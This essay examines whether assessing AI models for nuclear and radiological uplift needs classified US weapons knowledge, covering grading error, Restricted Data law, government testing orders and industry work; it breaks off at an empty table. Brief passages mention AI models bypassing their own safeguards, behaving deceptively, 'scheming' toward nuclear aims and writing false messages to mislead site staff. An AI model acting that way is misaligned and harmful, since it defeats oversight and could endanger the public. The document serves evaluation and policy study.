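# Does assessing AI nuclear and radiological uplift require classified weapons knowledge?

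## How a nuclear uplift assessment works and which knowledge is secret

A nuclear uplift assessment tests whether an AI model would raise someone's chance of causing nuclear or radiological harm above what it would be without the model. Testers call this increase "uplift". The harm may be a nuclear explosion, the theft of plutonium or enriched uranium that could fuel one, or the use of a radiological device, which spreads radioactive material or exposes people to it without a nuclear explosion. Developers usually run the assessment before they release a model, alongside similar tests for chemical and biological weapons. The four fields are together called CBRN.

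US law keeps much of the government's knowledge of nuclear weapons secret, and only specialists with government authorisation, called cleared experts, may see it. Some developers and officials conclude that nobody else can tell whether a model's nuclear answers are accurate and dangerous. Others reply that open methods are enough to answer the questions that matter, or that a verdict outsiders cannot check does little to resolve the question.

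When a model answers a question about weapons, a tester has to judge whether the answer is correct and whether it would help someone build a weapon. The first judgment requires knowing the correct answer. A physicist without a clearance may catch the gross mistakes but still be unable to say whether the rest agrees with what weapons laboratories have learned by experiment. A correct answer may also give a would-be bomb-maker nothing new, as with an account of fission that any library holds. To judge whether it helps, the tester needs to know who might use it, what they already have and where such people get stuck. All of this is reference knowledge, the material against which a grader judges a model's output, and the dispute is about how much of it has to be secret.

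### From a threat actor to a threshold

The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft guideline, recommends that developers write a threat profile before testing a model. The profile names an actor, the chain of tasks that leads to the harm, the tasks a model could help with, and the harm itself. A realistic profile already requires reference knowledge, because developers need to know what has stopped such actors before. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026), a research update from the AI companies' industry body, says that without realistic information on threats and vulnerabilities, developers struggle to map the pathways to harm, design tests and set thresholds. The missing information concerns the protection of civilian nuclear sites and materials, so governments withhold more than bomb physics.

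*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) gives a worked example of the whole process. The team, from Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights, had 527 groups of non-experts plan chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks on paper. For the nuclear part, they accepted people who had taken at most two courses in nuclear science. They set no minimum because introductory courses teach little about weapon design. The task was to acquire weapons-usable material and move it. Participants did not have to design a device, so the study had no designs to grade and did not need secret design data. It also left open what the model might do for a trained physicist or a state programme.

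Next the tester writes the questions. Some testers write short ones with an answer key, while Gupta and colleagues set a long task and let people use the model as they liked. An answer key on the details of weapon design would probably be secret, so testers without clearances often use a proxy test, an unclassified test whose result they take as a sign of ability on the secret task. For red-teaming, in which people try to draw harmful outputs from a model, the U.S. AI Safety Institute advises choosing proxies that are at least as easy as the real harm. If the red team fails at the easier task, its failure gives some reassurance about the harder one. But in the nuclear case, someone has to know how hard the secret task is before anyone can say that the proxy is easier.

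The next step is elicitation, in which testers try to get the best performance they can from the model. They reword prompts, connect the model to other software or train it further on the task. The institute's draft recommends all of these, as well as allowing for attackers who can put in more effort than the testers did. Most of this work requires skill with models and no nuclear secrets, although a specialist may pursue a promising partial answer that a generalist would drop.

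Measuring uplift also requires a comparison. Gupta and colleagues had one group of participants plan with an ordinary internet search and another plan with the model from the start. A third group planned without the model on one day and revised their plans with it on another. This let the researchers measure help with writing a new plan ("generative uplift") separately from help with improving an old one ("revisionist uplift").

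At least two technical and two operational experts then read each plan without knowing whether a model had helped. The operational experts came from fields such as terrorism research, intelligence and law enforcement. The technical experts scored the accuracy of each step on an 11-point scale and separately estimated the step's chance of success as a percentage. Technical graders could qualify through doctoral study, expertise in CBRN weapons or, for the nuclear and radiological plans, decades of technical work at reactors. Reactor experience is a sensible qualification for judging how someone proposes to handle nuclear material, but it would do little to prepare a grader to assess a weapon design.

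The last part of an assessment is the threshold at which the developer must act. Amazon's safety framework sets it at expert-level instruction that gives a non-expert "material uplift", enough to reliably produce and deploy a CBRN weapon. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) marked the company down for leaving "material" undefined. Gupta and colleagues set a numerical threshold, requiring the model's effect on a score to be statistically significant, to equal at least a tenth of the length of the scale, and to appear in both new and revised plans.

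They also compared the plans with past cases. A database of nuclear and radioactive material outside official control listed 23 known thefts or transfers of high-threat nuclear material. The material was later recovered in 19 of them, which implies a success rate of about 17%. The more sceptical of the two panels of graders gave the model-assisted nuclear plans an average 8% chance of success, which is below that benchmark. The benchmark is weak, however, because it leaves out thefts and transfers that nobody detected. The database is also closed to the public, so an assessment that uses no classified information can still depend on reference data that outsiders cannot inspect.

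### "Is it accurate?" and "is it dangerous?"

The results of the same study show why graders have to keep these two judgements apart. Graders rated 69% of the model-assisted chemical plans and 68% of the radiological ones as expert-level or better. On that measure the model was equally good in both fields, yet only the radiological plans showed material uplift. Among the nuclear plans, 26% reached expert level, well past the 10% mark that the researchers had set for that measure, and there was no material uplift at all. (Amazon then retrained the model and updated its content filters to deal with the radiological result, and on a retest the model fell below the thresholds.)

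The expert-level rating covers clarity and depth as well as correctness, so it does not measure accuracy alone. The estimates of success are opinions, because nobody could test the plans by carrying them out. Still, a test that rated only the quality of the instruction would have made chemistry look as alarming as radiological devices.

Assessors can check an answer's accuracy by comparing it with the facts. To judge its danger, they must compare what the same person could do with and without the model, given the other obstacles that person faces. An accurate answer may be harmless because textbooks already contain it, or because the user has no plutonium and no way to get any. An answer with mistakes may still be dangerous if it saves the user months of searching. Accuracy is therefore only one factor in judging danger, and it matters partly because a confident wrong answer could set a user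 back.

Judging whether a model's answers about weapon design are accurate can require secret physics and engineering data from weapons programmes. Judging whether the answers are dangerous can require secret intelligence about who is trying to get a weapon and what has stopped them. It also requires much that is not secret, such as knowing what a person can find with a search engine in an afternoon.

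### What the law keeps secret

In the United States, the physics and engineering part of this knowledge is legally called Restricted Data. Congress created the category in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 and kept it, with small changes, in the Act of 1954. It covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of "special nuclear material" (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and on the use of that material to produce energy. It excludes only data that the government has declassified or moved to another category. The breadth was deliberate. Quist recounts in *Security Classification of Information* that the first draft of the 1946 law would have left basic science free and restricted only the related technical information. The line between them proved hard to draw, and the final law controlled both.

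Ordinary classified information, officially called National Security Information, becomes secret when an official decides, under a presidential order, that it needs protection. Restricted Data is secret without any such decision from the moment someone produces it, whether in a government laboratory or at home, so lawyers call it "born secret" or "born classified". Quist describes this rule as unique to Restricted Data. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), the secrecy does not expire, and a leak does not automatically end it.

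To see Restricted Data, a person needs a security clearance, training in the rules and a job that requires the information. The Department of Energy's "Q" clearance gives access to all levels of it, and its "L" clearance gives access only to the lowest, Confidential. The government can move data that mainly concern the military use of weapons into a category called Formerly Restricted Data. Despite the name, these data remain classified, but military personnel can see them with an ordinary military clearance.

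Many of the people who hold this knowledge work for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a semi-autonomous agency inside the Department of Energy, or for the laboratories it oversees. The NNSA maintains the nuclear stockpile and works against proliferation. Its weapons scientists work at three national laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, where they can check a technical claim against the record of past designs and tests. The agency also has an office for counterterrorism and counterproliferation. ExchangeMonitor's *Wrap up* (2026) reported that this office had led an American delegation to a British defence ministry meeting on nuclear forensics that covered components of improvised nuclear devices. The NNSA therefore has information that helps in judging whether a claim is dangerous as well as whether it is accurate. Anthropic, whose Claude models the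 agency has tested, said that a private company has trouble assessing the risk alone because weapons information is sensitive.

The law restricts some information that isn't classified. In 1980 Congress authorized the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to protect "Safeguards Information", the details of how licensed operators guard nuclear material and vital equipment against theft and sabotage. For an assessment of theft, these details can matter more than any weapon design. The NNSA's nuclear risk indicators, a list of signs that a conversation may concern weapons development, are also controlled but unclassified. The agency wrote them at a level that it could share with Anthropic, which used them to build an automatic filter.

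Much nuclear knowledge is open. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, officials presume that basic science, most civilian reactor technology, the general effects of nuclear weapons and general descriptions of how plants make nuclear material are unclassified. They presume that detailed weapon designs, the vulnerabilities of American weapons and the details of critical steps in material production are secret. Whether information is classified therefore often depends on how specific it is. A physicist without a security clearance can grade a textbook-level answer with some confidence, but has less to go on as answers become more detailed, and the detailed answers are the ones a tester would worry about most.

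When new information fits the definition, the Energy Department's director of classification considers whether releasing it would help terrorists, or significantly help an adversary, to develop a weapon. The director also considers whether knowledgeable people already know the information and what the public would gain from it. If there is significant doubt about the need for secrecy, the director must not classify it. This judgement is about release to the whole world and, unlike an uplift study, involves no comparison group. A fact can be secret because it would help a foreign weapons programme and still be useless to a novice in such a study.

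Cleared people who find suspected Restricted Data in open literature must not confirm that it is secret or technically accurate, because the confirmation can do more damage than the publication did. The same reasoning applies to grading a model's answers. Marking an answer correct would confirm the physics to anyone who saw the grade, so the grade may be as sensitive as the answer key.

### When a model writes the text

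A model trained only on public sources can still produce text that may count as Restricted Data, because the legal definition depends on what the data concern, regardless of where the author found them. The rules on "association" and "compilation" also let officials classify a combination of individually unclassified facts if the combination reveals something secret or adds enough value. These rules are relevant because combining scattered facts is a common use of language models.

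In *AI "Born Secret"?*, Zhang and Henderson see a high chance of liability under the Atomic Energy Act even when a model works from public sources. They reason by analogy from the 1979 case over a hydrogen bomb article in the magazine *The Progressive*, a decision that doesn't bind other courts. If a company keeps the model on its own servers and can filter its outputs, perhaps only those outputs are born secret. If it publishes the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and anyone can retrieve the data from them, the weights themselves might be born secret.

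Read strictly, the regulations give a developer some grounds to argue that its transcripts are not Restricted Data until the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy classifies them. Only those two officials can classify privately generated information as Restricted Data. They must do so in writing, and the department must then announce publicly that it has made a decision. Quist dates the first use of this power to June 2001, for information on a laser process for separating isotopes. But the same regulations presume that new information within the definition is classified until an official decides, and Quist points out that the Act gives the government power only to declassify such data. On that view, the transcripts would already be Restricted Data before the Secretary signed anything.

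*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) says that the First Amendment probably protects text that people create with language models. Courts presume that most orders blocking publication in advance are unconstitutional, and the government must show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to defend one. Working instructions for a nuclear weapon might well meet that test. These questions remain unsettled because no court has ruled on whether a model's output can be Restricted Data.

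A tester without a clearance might break the law without knowing it. The Atomic Energy Act does not forbid anyone to generate Restricted Data, only to pass it to people who lack authorisation. Quist notes the odd result that a person could create data and then have no right to possess them. A university team that got an accurate weapon design from a model might be in that position, and might break the law by sending the transcript to a colleague for a second opinion. The team would also have trouble telling whether the design was accurate, because it is not allowed to see the reference knowledge needed to check.

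## The case that only cleared government experts can judge

People who want the government to do the evaluating usually point to its expertise. Anthropic announced in November 2024 that the NNSA had been red-teaming its Claude 3 Sonnet model since April. The company believed this was the first time a frontier model, one of the most capable of its day, had been used in a top secret environment. In Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*, the company's national security policy lead, Marina Favaro, credited the federal government with "unique expertise needed to evaluate AI systems for certain national security risks". Wendin Smith, who ran the NNSA's counterterrorism and counterproliferation work, said the agency's expertise was "uniquely situated to support this type of evaluation".

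Favaro's claim is the stronger of the two. If government expertise is needed, an assessment without it is deficient, whereas Smith's wording would let others do most of the work with the agency's help. Neither statement gives the reasoning, but the secrecy rules and the government's own orders supply most of it. The argument has five premises:

1. The correct answers to the questions that matter are secret.
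2. Knowledge of which technical details have held weapons programmes back is also secret.
3. So is intelligence on what today's adversaries lack.
4. Anyone who writes a good set of test questions may create Restricted Data in the process.
5. Nobody may settle a disputed answer by building the device and testing it.

To establish that *only* cleared experts can judge, one must show that a careful grader without classified knowledge could not reach a sound verdict at all. Showing that such knowledge makes someone a better grader is fairly easy, but it is not enough.

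### When the answer key is secret

The premise that the answers are secret is true of some subjects and false of others. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, officials presume that the properties of uranium and plutonium at ordinary temperature and pressure are unclassified, but that the properties of materials under the conditions of a nuclear explosion are Restricted Data if their main use is in weapon design. Most technology for reprocessing spent fuel is open, while most technology for enriching uranium is not. An uncleared metallurgist could therefore confidently grade a model's account of plutonium on a laboratory bench, but would have to rely on theory and unofficial publications to grade its account of the same metal inside an exploding weapon.

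Some classified answers are nevertheless in public libraries, because information stays classified after it leaks. An uncleared grader may find the right answer there among several wrong ones. The cleared grader's advantage in such a case is being able to confirm which one is right.

A hypothetical example shows how much confirmation is worth. Suppose that a share *a* of a model's answers is correct. A grader accepts correct answers at a rate *s* and rejects wrong ones at a rate *p*. The grader will then report this score:

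measured score = *s*·*a* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *a*)

The first term counts correct answers that the grader accepts, and the second counts wrong answers that the grader accepts. Suppose an uncleared physicist recognises 80% of correct answers (*s* = 0.8) but catches only 60% of wrong ones (*p* = 0.6), because a plausible mistake about a secret quantity looks much like the truth. Suppose also that a cleared grader is right 95% of the time on both correct and wrong answers.

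| True share correct | Score from the uncleared grader | Score from the cleared grader |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44% | 14% |
| 30% | 52% | 32% |

The uncleared grader makes a poor model look middling. Rearranging the formula shows why:

measured score = (1 − *p*) + (*s* + *p* − 1)·*a*

With these numbers, the score is 40% plus four-tenths of the true share, so a model that got every question wrong would still score 40%. A developer who planned to act at 40% correct would act on both models, although the true share for each is well below 40%.

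The same arithmetic shrinks differences. The two models are really 20 points apart, but the uncleared grader sees a gap of only 8. An uplift study also measures a difference, so poor grading would shrink its result too. The formula doesn't apply directly to plans scored on a graded scale, as in the study by Gupta and colleagues. But under a threshold like theirs, a tenth of the scale, a true effect of 20 points would miss the threshold if it were measured as 8. An uncleared grader could therefore overstate how much a model knows and, in the same study, understate how much it helps.

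The ranking of models is more reliable. As long as *s* + *p* is more than 1, a model with more correct answers gets a higher score on average. If the sum is 1, the grader accepts right and wrong answers equally often, so every model gets the same score on average. If it is less than 1, the ranking reverses.

This assumes that the grader makes mistakes at the same rate for every model, which may not be true. Suppose the 10% model writes more persuasively, and the grader catches only 40% of its wrong answers instead of 60%. Its score rises to 62%, while the 30% model's stays at 52%. Newer models tend to write more fluently than older ones, so a tester comparing scores across releases could mistake an improvement in writing for an improvement in physics ability.

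A tester who knows *s* and *p* can solve the formula for the true share, as epidemiologists do with imperfect diagnostic tests, but the result is sensitive to errors in those values. If the tester believes that the grader catches 70% of wrong answers when it really catches 60%, the measured 44% converts to 28% correct, nearly three times the true share. To find the real error rates, someone has to check a sample of the grades against the secret answer key.

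They would need it only for the sample, though. A cleared expert could mark a hundred answers, and the uncleared tester could use the error rates to correct thousands of others, as long as new models kept making the same sort of mistakes. The tester could also do without the key by grading leniently. A grader who accepts every answer that might be correct will never report a score below the true one, so a low score is good evidence of a weak model. But a strong model that writes a plausible answer to every question would score near 100%, and the tester would learn almost nothing about how many of its answers were right.

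Measuring the accuracy of detailed weapons answers therefore seems to require classified knowledge at some stage. OpenAI acknowledges that its own nuclear tests are unclassified and that a comprehensive assessment could require classified information. Classified knowledge is helpful but not necessary for ranking models or for determining that a weak one isn't dangerous.

### What holds a programme back

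This kind of score counts every answer equally, even though some answers would help a weapons programme more than others. An answer that gets nine routine steps right and the one hard step wrong may earn nine marks out of ten but be useless to a builder. A short answer that solves a problem that has stalled a programme for years would earn only one mark. To weight the questions properly, the tester has to know which problems are hard.

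The US government puts some of this knowledge in a separate legal category called Transclassified Foreign Nuclear Information. It covers the nuclear programmes of other countries and of "subnational groups", which can include terrorists. The Energy Department and the Director of National Intelligence move such information out of Restricted Data when intelligence work requires it, and agencies then protect it much as they do ordinary classified information. The argument's "cleared expert" is therefore probably a team, since a weapon designer at Los Alamos may know the physics without having seen the intelligence on a particular foreign programme, and an analyst who has read that intelligence may be unable to assess a design.

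How much the assessment depends on knowing these obstacles varies with who is assumed to be using the model. A novice's main obstacle is getting weapons-usable material, and anyone can know that. A state programme with trained physicists and its own material may be stuck on a far more specific problem, known to its own staff and perhaps a few foreign intelligence services. An outsider could list likely problems from published histories, but censors have removed details from those histories, possibly the ones that mattered most. For uplift to states, the premise therefore comes close to showing that assessors need secret knowledge.

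The premise about adversaries is weaker, because a tester can replace the intelligence with a pessimistic assumption that the adversary already has everything except what the model can supply. If the model would not help even that adversary, the tester does not need to know what real adversaries lack. However, this assumption produces false alarms. Few real groups are that close to having a weapon, and a developer who assumed they were would block a good deal of ordinary physics and engineering. Testers can use intelligence to tell which alarms deserve attention, but it goes out of date. A model may stay in use for years after the assessment, and people can keep downloaded weights indefinitely, while adversaries hire new staff and solve old problems.

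### When the test and the grades are secret too

Suppose a cleared physicist writes the ideal test. Under the regulations, anyone who produces a document that might contain Restricted Data must protect it at the highest level it might need until a trained classifier has reviewed it. The rule applies even if the author took every fact from the open literature. If no existing guidance covers the subject, the question goes to the Energy Department's director of classification, who has 90 days to decide whether the information is newly secret. Until then, the document counts as at least Secret.

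The rule on compilation could also apply to a good test, even if every fact in it is harmless. Its author has picked the few dozen questions whose answers matter from all possible questions about nuclear weapons. A weapons programme would learn where to look from the questions alone. Classifiers do not mark this kind of document paragraph by paragraph, so a tester could not tell from the markings which questions were safe to share with outsiders.

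The same concern about selection appears in the Department of Energy's "no comment" policy, *Classification Bulletin GEN-16, Revision 2* (2014). Cleared employees may collect published material on a topic such as uranium centrifuges, but they must not limit the collection to publications that contain classified information, because the collection would then show which publications contain it.

Under the bulletin, an employee comments by confirming a secret or doing anything that would let an uncleared person find one in the open literature. Writing "correct" in the margin of a publication counts as a comment, as does any other note that shows which passage is secret, but reading the publication does not. An employee who intentionally verifies such information for an uncleared person faces sanctions ranging from administrative measures to criminal penalties. EFCOG, an association of the department's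 contractors, still taught the policy in its 2023 training slides, on the grounds that a comment can add credibility to what is already public.

The department wrote the bulletin with books, news articles and websites in mind, and a transcript from a private test is not open literature. But if the public can use the model, a published grade would have the same effect as the margin note, because anyone could ask the model the same question, get much the same answer and look up the grade.

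Marking an answer wrong can reveal as much as marking it right. If a question has two possible answers, ruling out one establishes the other, and if it has four, three wrong marks are enough. Total scores can also reveal answers. Someone who resubmits a set of answers with one changed can tell from the new total whether the change was an improvement. A developer that submits successive versions of a model for testing on the same questions, and gets an exact score each time, could in principle reconstruct part of the answer key without meaning to.

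The bulletin warns that an official who answers most questions but says "no comment" to one may confirm that the answer to that one is secret. It recommends replying "We do not comment on this type of information" to every question on the subject. Applied to AI models, this suggests that an agency that publicly cleared nine models and said nothing about a tenth would reveal a concern about the tenth. Saying nothing about any of them is safer. Anthropic disclosed no findings from its pilot with the NNSA.

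The policy also affects tests that outsiders write. Suppose a university publishes a set of nuclear questions with an answer key, and two of the answers are wrong. A weapons scientist who notices may correct a mistake if the right answer is definitely unclassified, but must keep quiet if it is secret. Even correcting only the unclassified mistakes could reveal which answers touch on secrets. Errors in an open test are therefore likely to survive where they matter most, because the law bars the people best able to fix them from doing so.

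All this shows that the best possible test and its detailed grades would have to stay in a secure facility. It does not show that an uncleared grader would get the grades wrong, because the restriction is legal and would apply even to an outsider who knew all of the physics. The restriction is also not absolute, since the bulletin has a formal procedure for official confirmation when safety, public health "or other concerns" require the department to discuss a document. A short verdict, such as that a model needs stronger safeguards, would also reveal far less than a marked answer sheet.

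The secrecy rules require a clearance, but a person can hold one without working for the government. The bulletin covers contractors' employees as well as federal staff, and the regulations let a contractor's employee serve as a classifier. S. 2938, a U.S. Senate bill from September 2025, would have set up classified testing of advanced AI at the Energy Department and allowed classified assessments by third parties "to the extent feasible". Supporters of the argument often treat "cleared" and "government" as the same thing, but its premises support only the claim that the experts must be cleared.

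### When nobody can run the experiment

Testers can check a model's computer code by running it, but they can't check its weapon design by building it, because US law forbids private persons to make nuclear weapons. The nearest substitute is the record of past nuclear tests, together with the calculations that weapons scientists have checked against it. For American tests, officials presume that the date, the place and a broad range for the yield, such as "less than 20 kilotons", are unclassified. Most of the detailed measurements that would help settle an argument about a design are secret.

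This gives the cleared grader a real but limited advantage, since the laboratories are not going to build a model's design and explode it to check a grade either. The grader can compare the design with anything similar in the archive, but has to extrapolate if it is unlike anything the laboratories have tested, and nobody can measure how often such judgements are wrong. In the Nth Country Experiment of the 1960s, an American weapons laboratory asked young physicists without access to weapons data to design a bomb, and the experts who judged the design also had to do so on paper.

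The lack of an experiment is a reason to consult people who know the archive, and also to doubt anyone, cleared or not, who claims certainty about an unfamiliar design. Some parts of a nuclear assessment don't have this difficulty. Testers can use ordinary means to check a model's estimate of a radiation dose or its account of how regulators license a radioactive source.

### The argument in US policy

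The White House (2024) adopted much of this reasoning in National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), which President Biden issued on 24 October 2024. The memorandum made the AI Safety Institute, a civilian body within the Commerce Department, responsible for voluntary unclassified testing of frontier models before release. The institute's remit covered cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and models that act autonomously, "not including nuclear risk", on which the Energy Department was to lead.

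The department, working mainly through the NNSA, had 120 days to seek to develop ways to do "rapid systematic testing" for nuclear and radiological risks. The order called for facilities that could run classified and unclassified tests, "including using restricted data and relevant classified threat information". The White House listed physics secrets and intelligence separately, and they are also separate premises in the argument. The order also called for automated tests, an interface for human red-teamers, and technical and legal arrangements for moving companies' models into secure facilities quickly.

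The NNSA had 180 days to complete a first evaluation of a frontier model, and had to finish within 30 days of receiving the model. It had to test the model as supplied and, where appropriate, a version that testers had trained further to improve its performance. From the 270th day, the department had to report to the President at least once a year. In each report, it had to summarise the findings, state whether the testing methods were adequate and state whether anyone needed to take corrective action, such as steps to stop models from disclosing Restricted Data.

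The order only partly supports the claim that cleared experts are indispensable. The White House also wanted unclassified tests, so it evidently thought they could contribute something. The order gave the NNSA the jobs of judging whether a model made nuclear harm more likely and protecting the government's secrets. Protecting secrets requires cleared people, because only someone with access to the classification guides can rule on whether an output is Restricted Data, but that ruling does not settle whether the output would help anyone.

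In June 2026 President Trump rescinded NSM-25 and its associated guidance and replaced them with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The new memorandum mainly aims to speed up military and intelligence use of AI, and its public text contains no order to test models for nuclear risk. It does require the Energy Secretary to help set up partnerships with willing companies to protect their technology from theft, and these may include joint red-teaming. The President also promised a classified annex within 90 days, so instructions on testing models for nuclear risk may exist out of public view. Nothing in the public text stops the NNSA from testing a model that a company offers it, but as far as the public can tell, the agency no longer has a duty to do so, and the deadlines and yearly reports attached to that duty are gone.

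A bill in the U.S. Congress would put a similar duty into law. The *AI Threat Output and Monitoring Incident Containment Act* (2026), or ATOMIC Act, would direct the NNSA to set up an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Nuclear Evaluation Program. Representative Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, introduced it on 27 July 2026 with Representative Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat. Maloy's reason is that the national laboratories already have "the world's leading nuclear security experts" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy Introduces the ATOMIC Act*, 2026). That is a good reason to use those experts, but it leaves open whether less expert graders would be good enough.

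Under the bill, the laboratories would test whether models generate sensitive nuclear information, bypass their own safeguards, behave deceptively or act unpredictably when the stakes are high. Developers would be required to provide secure access and technical information, whereas the 2024 testing was voluntary. Congress would get a first report within a year and annual updates for the programme's seven years. According to Jacobs' office, the duties would fall only on companies that had invested at least $2 billion in AI over the previous five years. The Deseret News reported instead that a company could meet the threshold through either that level of investment or the use of a very large amount of computing power. It also reported that the bill defines advanced AI by a training run of more than 10^26 arithmetic operations.

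The newspaper also set out the bill's definition of an "AI nuclear incident", which has five parts:

- A model generates information or assistance likely to serve someone who is unlawfully seeking a nuclear weapon or nuclear material.
- A model generates Restricted Data.
- Someone loses control of nuclear weapons, material or facilities.
- A foreign adversary or terrorist organisation gains access to such a system or interferes with it.
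- A model engages in "scheming", or covertly pursuing its own aims, in connection with weapons, materials, facilities or stockpiles.

The part about Restricted Data makes cleared graders indispensable because only they can apply that legal category with authority. It would also count many harmless outputs as incidents if officials read the category as broadly as the Atomic Energy Act defines it. The part about assistance is closer to what an uplift assessment measures, but cleared experts would have to show that their knowledge improved the assessment. Weapons designers have no special authority on scheming, which is a question about how a model behaves.

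Andrew Caprio, an aide to Maloy, defended the focus on large companies by arguing that smaller developers often train their models on the outputs of bigger ones, so testing the big models effectively tests the small ones too. This may be roughly true of a small model's knowledge, but it is much less convincing for safeguards, since a developer can copy a model's knowledge without copying its refusals.

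ExchangeMonitor's *Bill to direct NNSA to establish AI program reaches House committee* (2026) reported that the bill was before the House Science, Space and Technology Committee in late July, just as the House began its August recess. In early August, the American Institute of Physics' science bill tracker entry, *AI Threat Output and Monitoring Incident Containment Act of 2026* (2026), listed no action beyond the bill's introduction. Maloy and Jacobs have since joined Representative Don Beyer in a broader proposal, a discussion draft of a SAFE AI Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the draft would have a new regulator in the Commerce Department set up evaluations of advanced AI, and would let the government block dangerous models. NSM-25 had kept the Commerce Department out of nuclear testing.

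## The case that open methods answer the questions that matter

Most of the case for cleared experts concerns weapon design. People who favour open methods reply that a terrorist group would probably fail before design mattered, because it could not get the plutonium or highly enriched uranium that a nuclear explosive needs. They therefore think testers should mainly check whether a model helps someone steal that material. A thief has to get past guards and barriers and smuggle the material away, and testers can study much of this without knowing how a warhead works.

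### Why material comes first

The National Academies' *Nuclear Terrorism* (2024), a study Congress requested, identifies getting enough material as the biggest barrier to an improvised nuclear device, a crude bomb made from stolen plutonium or uranium. Groups outside government can't produce the material themselves. Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security specialist at Harvard, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that making the material took more than 90% of the work and money in the Manhattan Project (transcript on openparliament.ca). Weapons expertise is useless without material, and Weiner (2011) gives this as one reason more of the money for nuclear security has gone into protecting materials.

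Designing a crude bomb seems to be the easier part. Bunn told the committee that repeated studies by several governments had found it plausible that a terrorist group could make an unsafe, inefficient one. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance* (Case Lackner and Kara, 2025) accepts that public information might be enough to design it. This supports the case for open methods, because a model would add little to the design if a group could already find what it needs in public.

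A simple calculation makes the point. A group needs both the material and a device that works:

chance of success = chance of getting the material × chance of building a working device from it

Suppose a group has a 1 in 1,000 chance of stealing the material it needs and a 1 in 2 chance of then designing a working weapon (both figures are invented). Its overall chance of success is 1 in 2,000. Perfect design help from a model would double that chance, while help that made the theft ten times more likely to succeed would multiply it by ten. The hardest step has the most room for improvement, so a tester with limited time should begin there.

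But the result depends on the second figure. If the group had only a 1 in 50 chance of building a working device, perfect design help would multiply its overall chance of success by 50. A Council on Foreign Relations primer on terrorists' nuclear capabilities also describes getting the material as the hardest step, but it lists recruiting experts in many fields, getting specialised equipment and handling hazardous substances as further difficulties. It gives the example of Iraq, which had ample money and a dedicated research team but spent the 1980s trying to build a bomb and failed. Iraq also never produced enough material for a weapon, so its failure is weak evidence of how hard design is on its own.

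The National Academies add that states control almost all design expertise, and that open accounts of improvised devices are plentiful but of doubtful accuracy. A model that picked out the accurate accounts would be giving design help, and an uncleared grader might not notice. Design help may also make theft more likely. The committee worried that technical information online could encourage groups to seek material, and a group that trusted a model's design might decide that a theft was worth the risk. Because material is scarce, it makes sense to test for help with theft first, but help with design still needs to be tested.

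Some of the evidence for the scarcity argument is secret. The committee reviewed classified programmes and information during its 18 months of work, and put further support for its findings in a classified annex. A tester without a security clearance can use the published conclusion but has to take some of the evidence for it on trust.

### The Frontier Model Forum's way round the secrets

The Frontier Model Forum built on the scarcity of material in its update of 30 January 2026. In 2025 it held workshops with the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, a research and training organisation, to bring together AI developers and nuclear security specialists. Case Lackner and Kara, who wrote the Vienna Center's report on the project, describe two online meetings, in July and October, and consultations with experts from both fields. The Forum paid for the workshops, but the report's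 findings are Case Lackner and Kara's own.

The participants considered how a malicious person might use a general-purpose model to carry out a very destructive attack, but not the AI systems that nuclear plants run themselves. At the start, experts warned that progress on nuclear risk is hard without deep expertise and highly classified information. The Forum responds that testers can "effectively" avoid this problem by studying what has to happen before anyone builds a weapon, which means studying the physical and computer security of nuclear sites.

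The experts named two outcomes as the most severe: theft of material in a form and quantity that might be usable in a nuclear device, and facility sabotage that seriously harms people and the environment. For the Forum, the main question about a model is whether it makes either outcome meaningfully easier, and answering that requires knowing what has stopped attackers so far.

Nuclear sites rely on several independent layers of protection, with the strongest protection for the most sensitive targets. Operators try to detect intruders, slow them down and bring in a response force. They also keep site layouts, transport schedules and security system details secret. A language model can't physically breach a site, but it might weaken this secrecy by helping someone work out what the operator has tried to hide.

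The Forum identified three capabilities of concern:

- **Finding weaknesses.** A model might gather scattered public information about a site and draw conclusions that a person would miss or take months to reach.
- **Planning.** It might help an attacker draft a complicated plan, compare scenarios and improve the plan.
- **Deception.** It might write convincing false messages or produce false data to mislead staff and systems.

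All of them depend on collecting and combining information about sites and the people who work there. The civil nuclear industry has long published much about safety and operations. This may have been less risky when people had to request documents and read them one at a time. The Forum stresses that its list is preliminary and that the same capabilities matter for other critical infrastructure. It expects AI to speed up existing threats more than create new ones.

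Case Lackner and Kara report that participants in the workshops similarly expected models, in general, to help most with choosing a target and planning, and less with carrying out the attack, since an attacker at the most dangerous sites would probably need to be there in person. Some experts doubted that the newest models add much even to planning, because older software can also sift large amounts of data. Settling that question would require comparing a group using the new model with a group using the older tools.

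The Forum has not yet published such a comparison. Its update describes plans for threat models shared with governments and civil society, and for nuclear security tests that use no sensitive or classified information, among other work. It also calls for more information exchange between the two fields, arguing that security specialists can describe a credible threat to developers without revealing sensitive details. The update contains no test questions, results or thresholds, so testing without sensitive or classified information is still a proposal.

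Anthropic and the NNSA have done something similar on a small scale. They tested a filter they built together on hundreds of artificial cases generated from the NNSA's example prompts, which kept the agency's secrets and Anthropic's user data out of the exchange. But people with access to the secrets supplied the examples, and the test measured how well the filter recognises worrying conversations rather than uplift.

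A test that uses no classified data may also stay private. The Frontier Model Forum promises on its *AI-Nuclear Workstream* page to release material only after experts have reviewed it, because publications on the subject could spread dangerous information or draw attention to it.

### Five pathways compared

Secrecy hinders testers more on some pathways to harm than on others. The table's comparison is rough because nobody without access to the secret material can measure exactly how much of each subject it covers.

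| Pathway | How much is public | Who holds the rest |
|---|---|---|
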